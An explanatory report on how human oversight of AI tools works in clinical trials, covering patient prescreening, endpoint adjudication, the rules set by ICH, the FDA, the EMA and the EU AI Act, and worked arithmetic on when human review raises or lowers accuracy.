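# Human oversight of AI in clinical trials: patient eligibility, endpoint adjudication and trial decisions

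## Trial decisions that AI influences, and the terms of human oversight

A clinical trial tests a treatment on people according to a written plan called the protocol. The protocol sets out who may take part, how the trial assigns participants to the new treatment or a comparison, and which events count as outcomes, or endpoints, such as a death, a heart attack or a change on a scan. A sponsor, usually a drug company or a university, runs the trial and is responsible for it, and physicians known as investigators conduct it at each hospital. Much of their work involves making judgements from medical records. Large language models, AI systems that process and produce text, can now make a first attempt at many of these judgements. Human oversight means that a person can see, change or stop what such a system does. The value of that oversight depends on the decision.

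### One patient's path through a trial

A hypothetical 68-year-old woman with heart failure is a patient at a hospital recruiting for a drug trial. The hospital identifies her as a possible participant through prescreening, an initial search of medical records for people who may meet the trial's criteria. Without AI, a study coordinator does this by checking charts against each criterion. Database queries narrow the search, but symptoms and other illnesses often appear only in free-text notes, as *Translating evidence into practice* explains in describing how TrialGPT, a patient-matching system, was adapted for hospital use.

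AI systems can help match patients to trials by ranking trials or by classifying whether a patient meets each eligibility criterion. TrialGPT searches a collection of trials for a patient, and *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that it found over 90% of the relevant trials while cutting the candidates to less than 6% of the collection. RECTIFIER checks clinical notes against each criterion. The review *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* reports that it was 97.9% to 100% accurate on 13 criteria for a heart failure trial, compared with 91.7% to 100% for trained study staff. Hospitals have moved beyond experiments, and a legal article on Mondaq lists Cleveland Clinic (August 2025) and Mount Sinai's cancer centre (January 2026) among those that have announced AI matching tools.

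If the search identifies her, the investigator confirms that she is eligible and asks for her consent. The International Council for Harmonisation's *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice E6(R3)* (2025), its standard for trials whose results go to drug regulators, leaves ultimate responsibility with the investigator, even for delegated work. An AI system can therefore make a recommendation, for instance by laying out the evidence for each criterion, but the investigator decides.

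The next step is randomisation, which assigns participants to treatments by chance. The investigator follows the procedure and, in a blinded trial, breaks the treatment code only as the protocol allows. With a fixed allocation ratio, there is no judgement for a model to take over. Randomisation still matters here because AI errors before it affect who is in the trial, while later errors affect what is counted in the results.

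Eight months later the woman is admitted to hospital, short of breath. Someone has to notice that this may be an endpoint and assemble the file. *Aspirin to target arterial events in chronic kidney disease (ATTACK)* is the protocol of a trial that uses no AI for this. Staff cross-reference several data sources to build a record of the possible event, then collect and redact the documents. A model can do part of the sorting. *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* describes Fu-LLM, which makes a preliminary classification of deaths, hospitalisations and medication use. Its developers tested it on 1,046 vignettes of follow-up calls from three centres in a Chinese randomised trial, and report that it did better than human adjudicators in a simulated comparison.

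Endpoint adjudication determines whether her admission counts. In this process, a clinical events committee usually applies written definitions to decide whether a reported event or image is a trial outcome. The committee is a group of physicians who usually do not know which treatment the patient received. In ATTACK, two reviewers discuss each case, and the committee's chair decides if they cannot agree. *When do we need clinical endpoint adjudication in clinical trials?* calls central adjudication the current gold standard and describes its aim as consistent and accurate evaluation of suspected events.

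AI systems can classify these files too. *Applications of AI in Event Adjudication* (Badrouchi, 2025) presents a system trained on thousands of committee decisions. On files from DELIVER, a heart failure trial, its classifications matched the committee's in 83% of all cases and in 96% of the cases it classified with high confidence. If physicians stop reviewing every file and skip the high-confidence ones, the system will decide those cases instead of only classifying them.

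Patients' data may also feed an interim analysis, a look at the results while the trial is still running. An independent data monitoring committee reviews these results and advises the sponsor or the steering committee whether to continue, change or stop the trial. OPTION, a stroke trial described in *A multicenter, prospective, randomized, open-label, blinded endpoint trial of intravenous thrombolysis*, planned safety reviews after 100, 200 and 300 patients and one efficacy analysis after 284. Only its monitoring board would see the interim results. Patients enrolled so fast that the efficacy analysis lost its purpose, and in 2025 the steering committee followed the board's recommendation to cancel both that analysis and the third safety review, a decision that a stopping formula probably could not have made.

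The use of AI in trial decisions is still mostly planned. In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced two early-phase trials, one by AstraZeneca and one by Amgen, that are to report safety signals and endpoints to the agency in real time. The agency also proposed a pilot programme. Akin Gump's *FDA Makes Moves To Modernize Drug Development, Clinical Trial Paradigm* (2026) says that one of the pilot's aims is to find out whether AI can support dose selection and earlier "go/no-go" decisions. BioSpace's *US government launches AI-driven programs to overhaul clinical trials* reports that the US health research agency ARPA-H has since launched SURPASS, a programme to analyse trial data as they accumulate. ExecutiveGov's *HHS Unveils SURPASS Program to Modernize Clinical Trials* describes one part of it as an inference engine whose results should stay valid whenever in the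 trial someone requests them. That would make interim looks much more frequent, and a committee that meets every few months would have many results to catch up on.

### Three arrangements of oversight

The phrase "human in the loop" is a poor guide because it can describe almost any of these arrangements. *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials* (Woolley, Collins and colleagues, 2026) separates AI that produces an output for a human to decide on (in the loop), AI that acts while humans oversee it (on the loop), and AI that acts with no oversight (out of the loop). Two human reviewers and six language models applied this scheme to 15 trial registry records. The most common pattern, found in 13 records, was an AI output followed by a human decision. The reviewers and models agreed least about whether humans oversaw the AI's actions and whether a human had formed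 a view before seeing the output. The team worked from registry entries without linked publications, so some of the missing detail may exist elsewhere. Still, someone who reads only a trial's public record will often be unable to tell what the human's role was.

For the purpose of catching errors, the useful question is which cases reach a person. Three arrangements cover most of the practice.

**A human approves every output.** *Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework for Identification of Cutaneous Immune-Related Adverse Events* (2026) tested this approach on charts of patients who might have had skin reactions to cancer immunotherapy. The model produced an initial assessment with supporting evidence, which a trained reviewer could verify, modify or accept before making the final determination. A separate group of reviewers read the notes without the model for comparison. With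 this approach, a reviewer sees every assessment the model makes but may still accept a wrong one.

**A human sees only escalated cases.** Escalation means that the AI system sends a case to a human to decide. *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* describes a tool for early-phase cancer trials that labels patients eligible, not eligible or ambiguous. It emails the investigator a structured question about each ambiguous case, reclassifies the patient if the reply resolves the ambiguity, and otherwise leaves the case for manual classification. Its developers have tested it only on synthetic cases, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how it would perform on real charts. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (Oni, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works out which successive courses of treatment a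 cancer patient has had, a task used to build research cohorts and outside trial adjudication proper. The system estimates its confidence from earlier clinician decisions and sends clinicians the patients whose assignments have the least support. Their answers then go back to the model as precedents.

The share of cases that the system decides without escalation is its coverage. High coverage saves labour, and Badrouchi estimated that it could reduce manual review by about 84%. But when the system is confident and wrong, no one reviews the case. At 96% agreement, the committee would have decided roughly four in every hundred of the confident cases differently.

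**A human monitors totals and can halt the system.** A person watches aggregate figures, such as the proportion of patients the tool rejects at each hospital or the number of heart attacks it confirms each month, and suspends the tool if they drift. Nobody routinely reviews individual cases. Trials already have similar procedures. ICH describes centralised monitoring, in which qualified staff evaluate accumulating data across sites. It also describes ranges that the sponsor sets in advance, with an investigation if the data fall outside them. Aggregate figures can show that a tool has begun to reject half the patients at one site, but not that it misread one patient's chart.

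An override is a human decision that replaces the AI system's output. It requires a person who sees the output and has the authority to change it, so overrides are possible in any case under the first arrangement and in almost none under the third. A case can also be escalated to a person without an override. When TrialTriage marks a patient as ambiguous and an investigator rules the patient eligible, the investigator has not overridden the tool, because it gave no answer to replace. Studies that count such rulings as corrections will overstate the reviewer's usefulness.

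### Which errors come to light

If the prescreening tool wrongly flags the woman with heart failure as eligible, the mistake takes up staff time, but the investigator or the monitor will probably catch it. The investigator checks her against the criteria before enrolling her, and the monitor's tasks listed by ICH include verifying that the investigator enrols only eligible participants. If the tool wrongly rejects her, her name never reaches the investigator's list. She loses the chance to take part, the trial loses a participant, and neither she nor the trial staff will find out unless someone samples the rejected records.

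Two standard measures distinguish these mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of eligible patients (or real events) that a system identifies, and specificity is the share of ineligible patients (or non-events) that it correctly rejects. In prescreening, staff notice low specificity because the system gives them a long list of unsuitable candidates, whereas low sensitivity makes the tool look efficient. *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer* compared three language models, all since superseded, with manual review of 341 patient-trial pairings and found sensitivities from 83.3% to 92.2%. A hospital that relied on those models alone would have missed between 8 and 17 of every 100 eligible pairings, and staff could not have told this from the list.

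Endpoint errors are hidden in another way, because they become part of the trial's result. Many trials report this result as a hazard ratio, which compares the rate of events in the treatment group with the rate in the comparison group over the follow-up period. In PLATO, a trial of two anti-clotting drugs, the ratio was 0.84, meaning that the event rate was about 16% lower on ticagrelor than on clopidogrel. If a classifier counts false events equally often in both groups, it moves the ratio towards 1 and makes an effective drug look weaker. If it misses real events equally often in both groups, the ratio stays roughly the same, but the trial has fewer events and a less certain result. Errors that differ between the groups are more dangerous because they can create an apparent effect or hide a real one. Blinding guards against them imperfectly, because a side effect recorded in a patient's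 file can reveal the treatment.

How much the classification matters in practice is open to argument. *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* compared the two sources of endpoints in seven large trials. Committees confirmed between 87.9% and 99.2% of the cardiovascular deaths that investigators had reported, but only 61.6% to 88.0% of the heart failure hospitalisations. Treatment effects from the two sources correlated well across trials for deaths (R² of 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation). For hospitalisations, R² was 0.57, but the interval of 0.10 to 0.83 is too wide to settle how closely the effects agree. The critique *Impact of Central Event Adjudication on the PLATO Trial Results* attributes ticagrelor's apparent benefit to the central adjudication, but this claim is contested and concerns only one trial. The seven-trial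 comparison is better evidence, and it suggests that changing the adjudicator, whether human or machine, could alter a trial's result when the endpoint is an admission like the invented patient's.

In the same comparison, patients whose hospitalisations the committees rejected later died at about the same rate as patients whose hospitalisations they confirmed. This complicates grading an AI adjudicator, because committee decisions are the usual reference standard, the judgement researchers treat as correct when they measure accuracy.

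### What a review gains and what it costs

Once there is a reference standard, each review of an AI output has one of four outcomes, depending on whether the AI is right or wrong and whether the human accepts or overrides its output. The table shows these outcomes for 1,000 invented cases, 100 of which the AI gets wrong.

| | Human accepts | Human overrides |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (900 cases) | 873 stay right | 27 become wrong (harmful override) |
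| AI wrong (100 cases) | 60 stay wrong | 40 become right (correct override) |

The AI alone, meaning its output without human review, is right in 900 cases, or 90.0%. The AI-assisted result, after review, is right in 873 + 40 = 913 cases, or 91.3%. The difference is the net gain:

gain in accuracy = share of wrong outputs corrected − share of right outputs spoiled

In the example, the reviewer corrected 40% of the errors and spoiled 3% of the right outputs. Because there were nine times as many right outputs as errors, the reviewer corrected 4.0% of all cases and spoiled 2.7%, a net gain of only 1.3 percentage points.

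It helps to write the formula with rates. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the fraction of its errors that the reviewer corrects and *s* the fraction of its right outputs that the reviewer spoils. Then

gain = *e* × *c* − (1 − *e*) × *s*

If the same reviewer, with *c* at 40% and *s* at 3%, checks an improved system that errs in only 5% of cases, review corrects 2.0% of all cases and spoils 2.85%, so accuracy falls by 0.85 percentage points. This reviewer lowers accuracy whenever the system's error rate is below about 7%. A review step that used to help can therefore do harm once the model improves, even if the reviewer has not changed.

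Escalating only some cases changes the result, because a reviewer cannot introduce errors into outputs she never sees. Suppose the system escalates 200 of the original 1,000 cases, each with a provisional answer, and these contain 60 of the 100 errors. At the same rates as before, the reviewer corrects 24 errors and introduces about 4, which raises accuracy by roughly 2.0 percentage points while she reviews a fifth of the cases. She cannot correct the other 40 errors, because those cases are not escalated. The calculation also assumes that she is as reliable on hard cases as on easy ones, which is optimistic. Reviewers' habits, including automation bias (the tendency to accept an automated output despite evidence that it is wrong), affect the rates at which they correct and introduce errors.

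One complication with real data is that some decisions have more than two possible answers, as when a pathologist grades a biopsy on a scale, so a reviewer can replace one wrong grade with another. For such scales, researchers often report weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones, with 1 as perfect agreement. Another is that the formula gives every error the same weight. Thirteen more correct answers per thousand may not be a worthwhile gain if the reviewer's corrections mostly remove ineligible patients whom the investigator would have caught anyway, while her mistakes turn away eligible ones.

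## Who is responsible for the decision: rules for trials and for AI

In a drug trial, the investigator or the sponsor is responsible for any decision that follows from an AI tool's results, whether or not human review makes those results more accurate. The main regulatory texts on AI leave this unchanged, but they are less clear about how closely anyone must review the tool's output.

### What an investigator or sponsor can delegate

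In July 2026 the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, published a consolidated version of the ICH standard, the *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026). The guideline makes the investigator responsible for the medical care and safety of participants at her site and for the accuracy of the data she reports. The sponsor is responsible for the trial as a whole, including its design, the reliability of its results, and the choice and supervision of investigators and contractors. Both keep overall responsibility for any tasks they delegate.

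Overall responsibility for medical decisions lies with a qualified physician who is an investigator or sub-investigator in the trial, although local rules may also allow a dentist or another health professional to take this role. Other qualified professionals can deliver care and make particular decisions.

An investigator probably cannot delegate to software such as a language model. The guideline allows delegation to "persons or parties", and the investigator should make sure they are qualified, inform them about the protocol and keep a record of who they are. The glossary defines an investigator as a person, a sub-investigator as an individual member of the trial team, and a service provider as a person or organisation. Software fits none of these definitions. These passages do not address AI, so the conclusion is an inference from the wording, but a fairly safe one.

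The company that runs the model can be a delegate. If a sponsor offers a hospital a prescreening vendor's services, the investigator makes the final decision on whether the vendor is suitable, so she can refuse. However, under the guideline she bases that decision on information from the sponsor, who may have chosen the vendor.

The software counts as a computerised system, so it must be validated before use. Validation means showing that the system meets set requirements for completeness, accuracy and reliability, and that it works as intended. Later changes also need validation, in proportion to their risk. This matters for language models because a vendor can replace the underlying model during a trial.

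Responsibility for validating a system depends on who deployed it. Sponsors are responsible for their own systems, and hospitals for those they set up specifically for trials. If a site wants to use its ordinary clinical software in a trial, the sponsor should first assess whether it is fit for that use. A patient-matching tool in the hospital's record system that serves both care and research could fall under either of the last two rules, so the sponsor and hospital would benefit from agreeing in writing which one applies.

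EMA's text lists dosing, dose reductions and the collection of endpoint data among the critical functions that need validation. Software may therefore play a large part in serious decisions, and these provisions do not require a physician to redo each calculation. A person must be accountable for the decision, which is a weaker requirement than having a person make it.

The difference is greatest in prescreening. The investigator has to review data that bear on a participant's eligibility, including results from outside laboratories and imaging centres, but patients whom a tool has rejected never reach that review. The most relevant provision for them is the sponsor's duty to assess risks, including how detectable a given harm would be. A sponsor who took this duty seriously would treat wrongful rejections as a separate risk and plan a check for them.

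The sponsor is responsible for endpoint decisions. The guideline allows, but does not require, the sponsor to set up a clinical events committee. Members need relevant expertise, their conflicts of interest must be managed, and they must follow written procedures and document their decisions. By inference, a sponsor who replaced the committee with a classifier would not breach a duty to have one, but would have to validate the classifier as a system that produces endpoint data. A data monitoring committee is also optional under these provisions, and the sponsor makes the final decision on its advice.

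Under a second annex, which takes effect in the EU on 15 January 2027, the investigator's oversight can be direct supervision, contact by video or telephone, or only a review of the records, depending on the risk to participants and the importance of the data. The annex covers trials that use home visits, routine care or existing health data. Sponsors of AI tools will probably cite it to support light review.

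### The FDA's risk grid

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is a draft guidance for sponsors who use AI to produce information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes drug discovery and tools that only make work more efficient and do not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study. A classifier that decides which events count as endpoints is almost certainly covered. A prescreening tool is harder to classify, since it saves staff time but also affects who enters the trial. The agency encourages sponsors who are unsure to ask early.

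The draft sets out seven steps. The sponsor first defines the question the model will help answer, then defines the context of use, meaning the model's specific role and how far the decision depends on it, and rates the model's risk. The sponsor then plans tests that suit the risk, runs them, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate for that use.

The risk rating combines two factors:

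- **Model influence** is how much the model's output contributes to the answer compared with other evidence.
- **Decision consequence** is how serious the outcome would be if the decision were wrong.

The same model can therefore be low-risk in one trial and high-risk in another.

In the FDA's clinical example, a hypothetical Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after dosing. Some turned out to be at low risk, so the sponsor now proposes using a model to predict each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values. Participants rated low-risk would go home. The model's influence is high because its prediction alone determines who goes home. The consequence of a wrong decision is also high, because a participant who has the reaction at home may not get proper treatment. Together, these make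 the model risk high.

Adding a reviewer can reduce the model's influence but not the consequence, because the FDA rates the consequence without regard to how the sponsor uses the model. In the draft's manufacturing example, an AI system inspects the fill level of every vial of Drug B, an injectable. Staff also measure the volume in a sample of vials from each batch, and this independent check reduces the model's influence to low. The consequence of a wrong volume is still high, and the model risk is medium.

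No version of the Drug A example has a human reviewer, but the last row of the table applies the reasoning about vials to one.

| Arrangement | Model influence | Decision consequence | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A: the model alone decides who goes home | High | High | High (FDA) |
| Drug B: the model inspects every vial and staff measure a sample | Low | High | Medium (FDA) |
| Drug A: a physician reviews everyone the model would send home | Lower | High | Medium at best (inference) |

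On paper, then, the physician moves the model out of the highest risk category, but whether she makes participants safer depends on what she does. Suppose the trial has 1,000 participants and the model would send 800 of them home, 10 of whom need inpatient monitoring. The physician reviews all 800 and performs like the reviewer in the earlier invented example, correcting 40% of the model's wrong outputs and wrongly changing 3% of its right ones. She keeps 4 of the 10 in hospital and sends the other 6 home. She also keeps about 24 participants who could safely have left. This may be a good trade, since a night of monitoring is a small burden compared with an untreated reaction, but most of the dangerous errors remain. If a named reviewer is enough to lower the risk rating, the rating would be just as low if she approved all 800 without reading a chart.

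The analogy with the vials is also weak because measuring a vial produces new evidence that does not depend on the AI system. A physician adds little new evidence by looking at the model's score and the same laboratory values, but adds some by examining the participant or ordering another blood test before discharge. FDA seems to recognise this difference in the draft. If a model's credibility is insufficient for its risk, the sponsor can lower the model's influence by adding other types of evidence. FDA lists establishing controls to mitigate the risk as a separate option. Routine sign-off looks more like a control than like evidence, and if so, it would not change the model's influence.

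The agency may ask for minimal information about a model rated low-risk, but for one rated high-risk it may ask for everything on its list and more, with stricter performance criteria. A sponsor therefore has a reason to include a reviewer in the plan even if the reviewer achieves little.

The FDA guidance does not appear to be final, as the US health department's guidance database still listed it as a draft in July 2026. Even a final version would not be binding, because FDA guidance generally consists of recommendations and sponsors can use another approach that satisfies the law.

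### Human control in the European texts

The EMA's *Reflection paper on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024) also makes stricter demands of riskier uses. It distinguishes uses that put patients at high risk from those with a high impact on a regulator's decision, and a single tool can fall into both categories. The company that applies for or holds a drug's authorisation is responsible for making sure the models and data it uses are fit for purpose. Good clinical practice still applies in trials.

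The paper is fairly general about human control. It calls for a human-centric approach to developing and using AI, and for close human supervision when companies use AI to draft product information, since language models can produce plausible text that is wrong. The EMA was more specific when it qualified an AI tool for scoring liver biopsies, because it was judging one tool in one role.

In January 2026 the EMA and the FDA jointly issued *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development*, which lists ten principles. The first is that AI should be human-centric by design. Others call for a clear context of use, and for validation and oversight in proportion to risk. The agencies did not intend the list as a rulebook, and it does not specify which trial decisions a person must make.

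The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) is law, and it is more concrete about what the overseer must be able to do. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, a legal category. The provider has to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
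- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 also requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Oversight by a study coordinator who is allowed to see why a patient was rejected but not to reinstate them would fall short of both articles.

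It is unclear how many trial tools the Act covers. It exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A classifier that a university builds to adjudicate endpoints in its own trial has a good claim to this exemption. A commercial matching tool has a weaker claim, particularly if the hospital also uses it to find treatments for patients outside research. The position of general-purpose tools is somewhat clearer, because under the Act's preamble other AI systems remain covered even when researchers use them for research. The Act also exempts research and testing on an AI system before it reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions.

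Article 14 applies to a tool that is not exempt only if the tool counts as high-risk, which can happen in two ways. First, its use may be on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes the triage of emergency patients and decisions by public authorities on access to healthcare services, but not trial recruitment or endpoint adjudication. Second, the tool may itself be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and need an outside body's assessment under laws such as the one on medical devices. Software that recommends a participant's dose may well qualify in this second way. A classifier that only labels events for the final analysis and does not affect anyone's care probably does not, even though its errors could change the trial's result. The Act focuses on harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a misleading hazard ratio harms patients only indirectly and later.

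The duties for high-risk systems also do not apply yet. An amending law has moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to the trial tools that are most likely to be high-risk. Until then, oversight of these tools depends mainly on the rules for trials and medical devices.

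### A manufacturer that blamed its AI tool

On 2 April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), to a drug manufacturer in Livonia, Michigan, that had said its software failed to mention a rule. Inspectors had visited in October 2025, according to Manufacturing Chemist, and the letter has a section on the inappropriate use of AI. The company had used AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, to write drug specifications, procedures and production records. *Use of AI Agents leads to the first FDA Warning Letter* reports that the company had apparently used these documents without further review.

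The firm had also failed to carry out process validation, which shows that a manufacturing process reliably yields a product of the right quality. According to a guest column in Outsourced Pharma (2026), the firm told the FDA that it did not know the law required this because its AI tool had never flagged it. The FDA still faulted the firm for what *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes as excessive reliance on AI without adequate quality control oversight. The company has since stopped making drugs.

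The letter is consistent with draft guidance from fifteen months earlier, in which the FDA noted that a manufacturer's quality control unit is ultimately responsible for the finished drug when AI is part of production. It is also good evidence of how the agency would treat an investigator who enrolled an ineligible patient and blamed the matching tool. But the letter concerned manufacturing rules, not a trial, and it states the agency's position, not a court ruling. The case was also simple because nobody seems to have checked the documents. It doesn't settle what happens when a qualified person checks an AI output, signs it and is wrong. The letter is not evidence that the FDA opposes AI in general, since the agency announced its pilot of real-time trials in the same month, according to Mondaq.

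### Does a named reviewer count as a safeguard?

The texts make sure that someone is accountable, which gives that person a reason to be careful and gives regulators someone to question. But few of them call for evidence that the reviewer catches errors. Sponsors and vendors often treat the presence of a human reviewer as a safeguard in itself, which the texts only partly support.

The FDA's draft comes closest. When a human is in the loop, the FDA wants the evaluation to cover the "human-AI team" and not just the model in isolation. It also asks for confidence intervals, which show how uncertain each estimate is. For Drug A, a sponsor would have to report how many high-risk participants went home after the physician's review, not just the model's accuracy. If the FDA enforces this requirement, sponsors will have less incentive to add a reviewer for appearance's sake. The joint EMA–FDA principles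 similarly call for assessing the complete system, including how people and the AI interact, but neither document is binding.

Good clinical practice has more force but is less direct. The sponsor has to review periodically whether the measures that control risks "remain effective and relevant". If the trial's risk plan names human review as one of those measures, the sponsor should be checking that it works. But EMA's text does not specify a test for this, so a sponsor could satisfy an undemanding inspector with training records and signed forms. The text's detailed validation requirements apply to the computer system, and a tool can pass them even if its reviewer approves every output.

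Article 14 of the AI Act lies between the two. Its requirement that people oversee AI "effectively" is demanding, and its reference to automation bias shows that legislators knew a reviewer can be present and still miss errors. But it mostly lists abilities the overseer must have, and doesn't set a rate at which she must catch errors. A provider could show that the override button works without showing that overseers use it when they should.

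Even a willing sponsor may struggle to prove that human review corrects a tool's errors. Suppose the tool errs in 5% of cases and the sponsor tests the review on 200 cases, which would include about 10 errors. If the reviewer corrects 4 of the 10, the estimated correction rate is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 74%, so the reviewer could be nearly useless or rather good.

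Routine trial records will not settle the question either. Under the guideline, computerised systems should preserve the original entry, any later change and, where appropriate, the reason for it. An override should therefore leave a clear trace, but accepting the model's output leaves only an approval. An inspector who finds a thousand approvals and no overrides cannot tell from the log whether the model was always right or the reviewer had stopped checking its output.

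## Checking AI recommendations on patient eligibility

Approval logs are especially uninformative in prescreening, where reviewers usually see only the patients whom the AI system has accepted. The errors reviewers can correct depend on how the system turns a medical record into a recommendation and which parts of that process they can see and change.

### How a language model screens a record

Screening usually begins with an ordinary database search. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, tested RECTIFIER, a screening tool that uses a language model, in a heart failure trial called COPILOT-HF. The database search used coded data, including age, a heart failure diagnosis, and a visit and a measurement of the heart's pumping function in the past 24 months (Blood, 2025, *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Trials*). RECTIFIER then checked one inclusion criterion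 and 12 exclusion criteria for which the evidence was in free-text notes.

For the invented 68-year-old woman with heart failure, such a system would work roughly as follows:

1. The software retrieves the passages in her notes that seem most relevant to a criterion, such as whether she has symptoms of heart failure. Blood estimates that the model would cost about 150 times as much to run without this step.
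2. The model answers a question about the criterion from those passages.
3. It cites the passage that supports the answer.
4. The software combines the answers for all the criteria into one result for the patient.
5. Staff receive the result, often as a list of patients who appear eligible.

An error in retrieval is hard to spot later. If the software misses the only letter that mentions a patient's breathlessness, the model's answer may match the passages it was given and still be wrong about the patient.

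Combining the answers can also turn small error rates into a large one. Suppose a patient must pass all 13 criteria, and the model is right 98% of the time on each, with independent errors. The probability that the model gets all 13 right for an eligible patient is 0.98¹³, or about 77%, so the system turns away almost a quarter of eligible patients. An ineligible patient who fails a single criterion gets through at most 2% of the time. RECTIFIER's accuracy in its earlier study was 97.9% or higher on every criterion, and real errors probably cluster in the same difficult charts, so it should exclude fewer eligible patients than this example suggests. But the same asymmetry affects any system that requires patients to pass every criterion, so one that looks very accurate on each criterion can still exclude many eligible people.

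AI screening can find more eligible patients if it allows for a few missing or borderline criteria. Cleveland Clinic's *AI Can Reliably Unlock EHR Data to Determine Clinical Trial Eligibility* describes a system that screened 1,476 patients for a trial in transthyretin amyloidosis, a disease in which abnormal protein builds up in the heart and other organs. The system labelled each of 32 criteria as accept, reject, borderline or missing information. It counted a patient as a match even if information was missing for one or two criteria, or if one or two were borderline. Only four of its 46 matches met every criterion. A strict rule would have dropped the other 42, but investigators confirmed 39 of them as matches.

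### Where staff can intervene

The smallest correction is to a single criterion. If the model has marked the woman as a dialysis patient because a note mentions her husband's dialysis, a coordinator can read the cited passage, change the answer and let the software recombine the results. This takes little time and leaves a record of which criterion the model got wrong. It works less well when the passage is genuine but out of date, because the coordinator has to open the chart to find the later note. A clear explanation can also support a wrong answer. At Cleveland Clinic, reviewers could interpret all the system's justifications without going back to the chart, but when physicians checked a sample of 100 patients, almost 4% of the system's answers were wrong.

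An investigator can also overrule the AI's overall eligibility result for a patient, sometimes for reasons that are not in the protocol. Cleveland Clinic gives the example of advanced dementia. The AI may still have answered every question correctly, so a hospital that logs these decisions as corrections will underestimate the model's accuracy.

The third possibility is to reword the question, for example by replacing "significant kidney disease" with a specific laboratory limit so that the threshold is not left to the model. A new wording affects every patient, including those the tool has already rejected, so staff need to run those records again.

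The people who write the questions therefore have considerable power over who enters the trial. Cleveland Clinic's investigators and the vendor wrote a "scoping document" that interpreted the protocol for the system, and the researchers also used it as the rubric for judging the system's performance. If that interpretation was wrong, the system would follow it and its wrong answers would be scored as correct. Someone who did not write the questions should probably compare them with the protocol before screening starts.

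*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites interviews in which clinicians regarded being able to understand and override an AI recommendation as a non-negotiable safety feature.

### The RECTIFIER trial

The best evidence that AI-assisted prescreening speeds up recruitment comes from a randomised trial of RECTIFIER published in JAMA in February 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 4,476 patients who had passed the database search to either manual or AI-assisted screening. Staff had the same number of screening hours each week for both groups, according to Blood. Navigators then telephoned the patients found eligible, without knowing which method had selected them.

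| | Manual screening | AI-assisted screening |
|---|---|---|
| Patients assigned | 2,234 | 2,242 |
| Found eligible | 284 (12.7%) | 458 (20.4%) |
| Enrolled | 19 (0.9%) | 35 (1.6%) |
| Enrolled per 100 found eligible | 6.7 | 7.6 |

The counts of eligible and enrolled patients come from Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds*. The main outcome was the time to an eligibility determination. HealthDay's *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination* reports a subdistribution hazard ratio of 1.78, meaning that patients in the AI group reached this outcome considerably faster. (A subdistribution hazard ratio allows for other outcomes that prevent the one of interest.)

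Staff in the AI group reviewed the patients RECTIFIER had marked eligible. Mass General Brigham calls this a "short and rapid review" for outstanding issues, and its trial registration, *Manual Versus AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Screening Using Large-Language Models (MAPS-LLM)*, calls it an abbreviated final review. Neither account includes a review of the patients RECTIFIER had rejected, so staff could remove patients the tool had wrongly accepted but not restore those it had wrongly rejected.

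The enrolment result is encouraging but imprecise, because there were only 54 enrolments in total. The ratio between the groups was about 1.8, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1.05 to 3.2. Three of the researchers, including Blood, hold equity in AIwithCare, a related company.

Finding candidates faster does not always increase enrolment. *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* cites a randomised trial of 20,707 patients in which an accurate model had no effect on enrolment. The paper attributes this largely to the 23.2% of notifications that were for patients who lacked clinical factors needed for entry. RECTIFIER may have done better because it checked the notes for these factors and a person reviewed its list before anyone called a patient.

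### How many eligible patients the system missed

In the RECTIFIER trial, AI-assisted screening found more eligible patients in the same staff time. The trial did not show the tool's sensitivity, which is the share of all eligible patients that it found. Measuring sensitivity would require establishing the eligibility of patients the tool rejected.

An AI system can find more eligible patients than staff do and still miss a larger share of them. For example, a hospital might have 1,000 charts, 300 of which belong to eligible patients. In a month, staff read 500 charts and identify 135 of the 150 eligible patients in them. An AI system reads all 1,000 and identifies 180 of the 300. The system finds a third more patients, but it misses 40% of the eligible patients in the charts it reads, while staff miss 10%. The 500 charts that staff have not read are still due for review, whereas the charts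 of the 120 patients the system wrongly rejected appear to need none.

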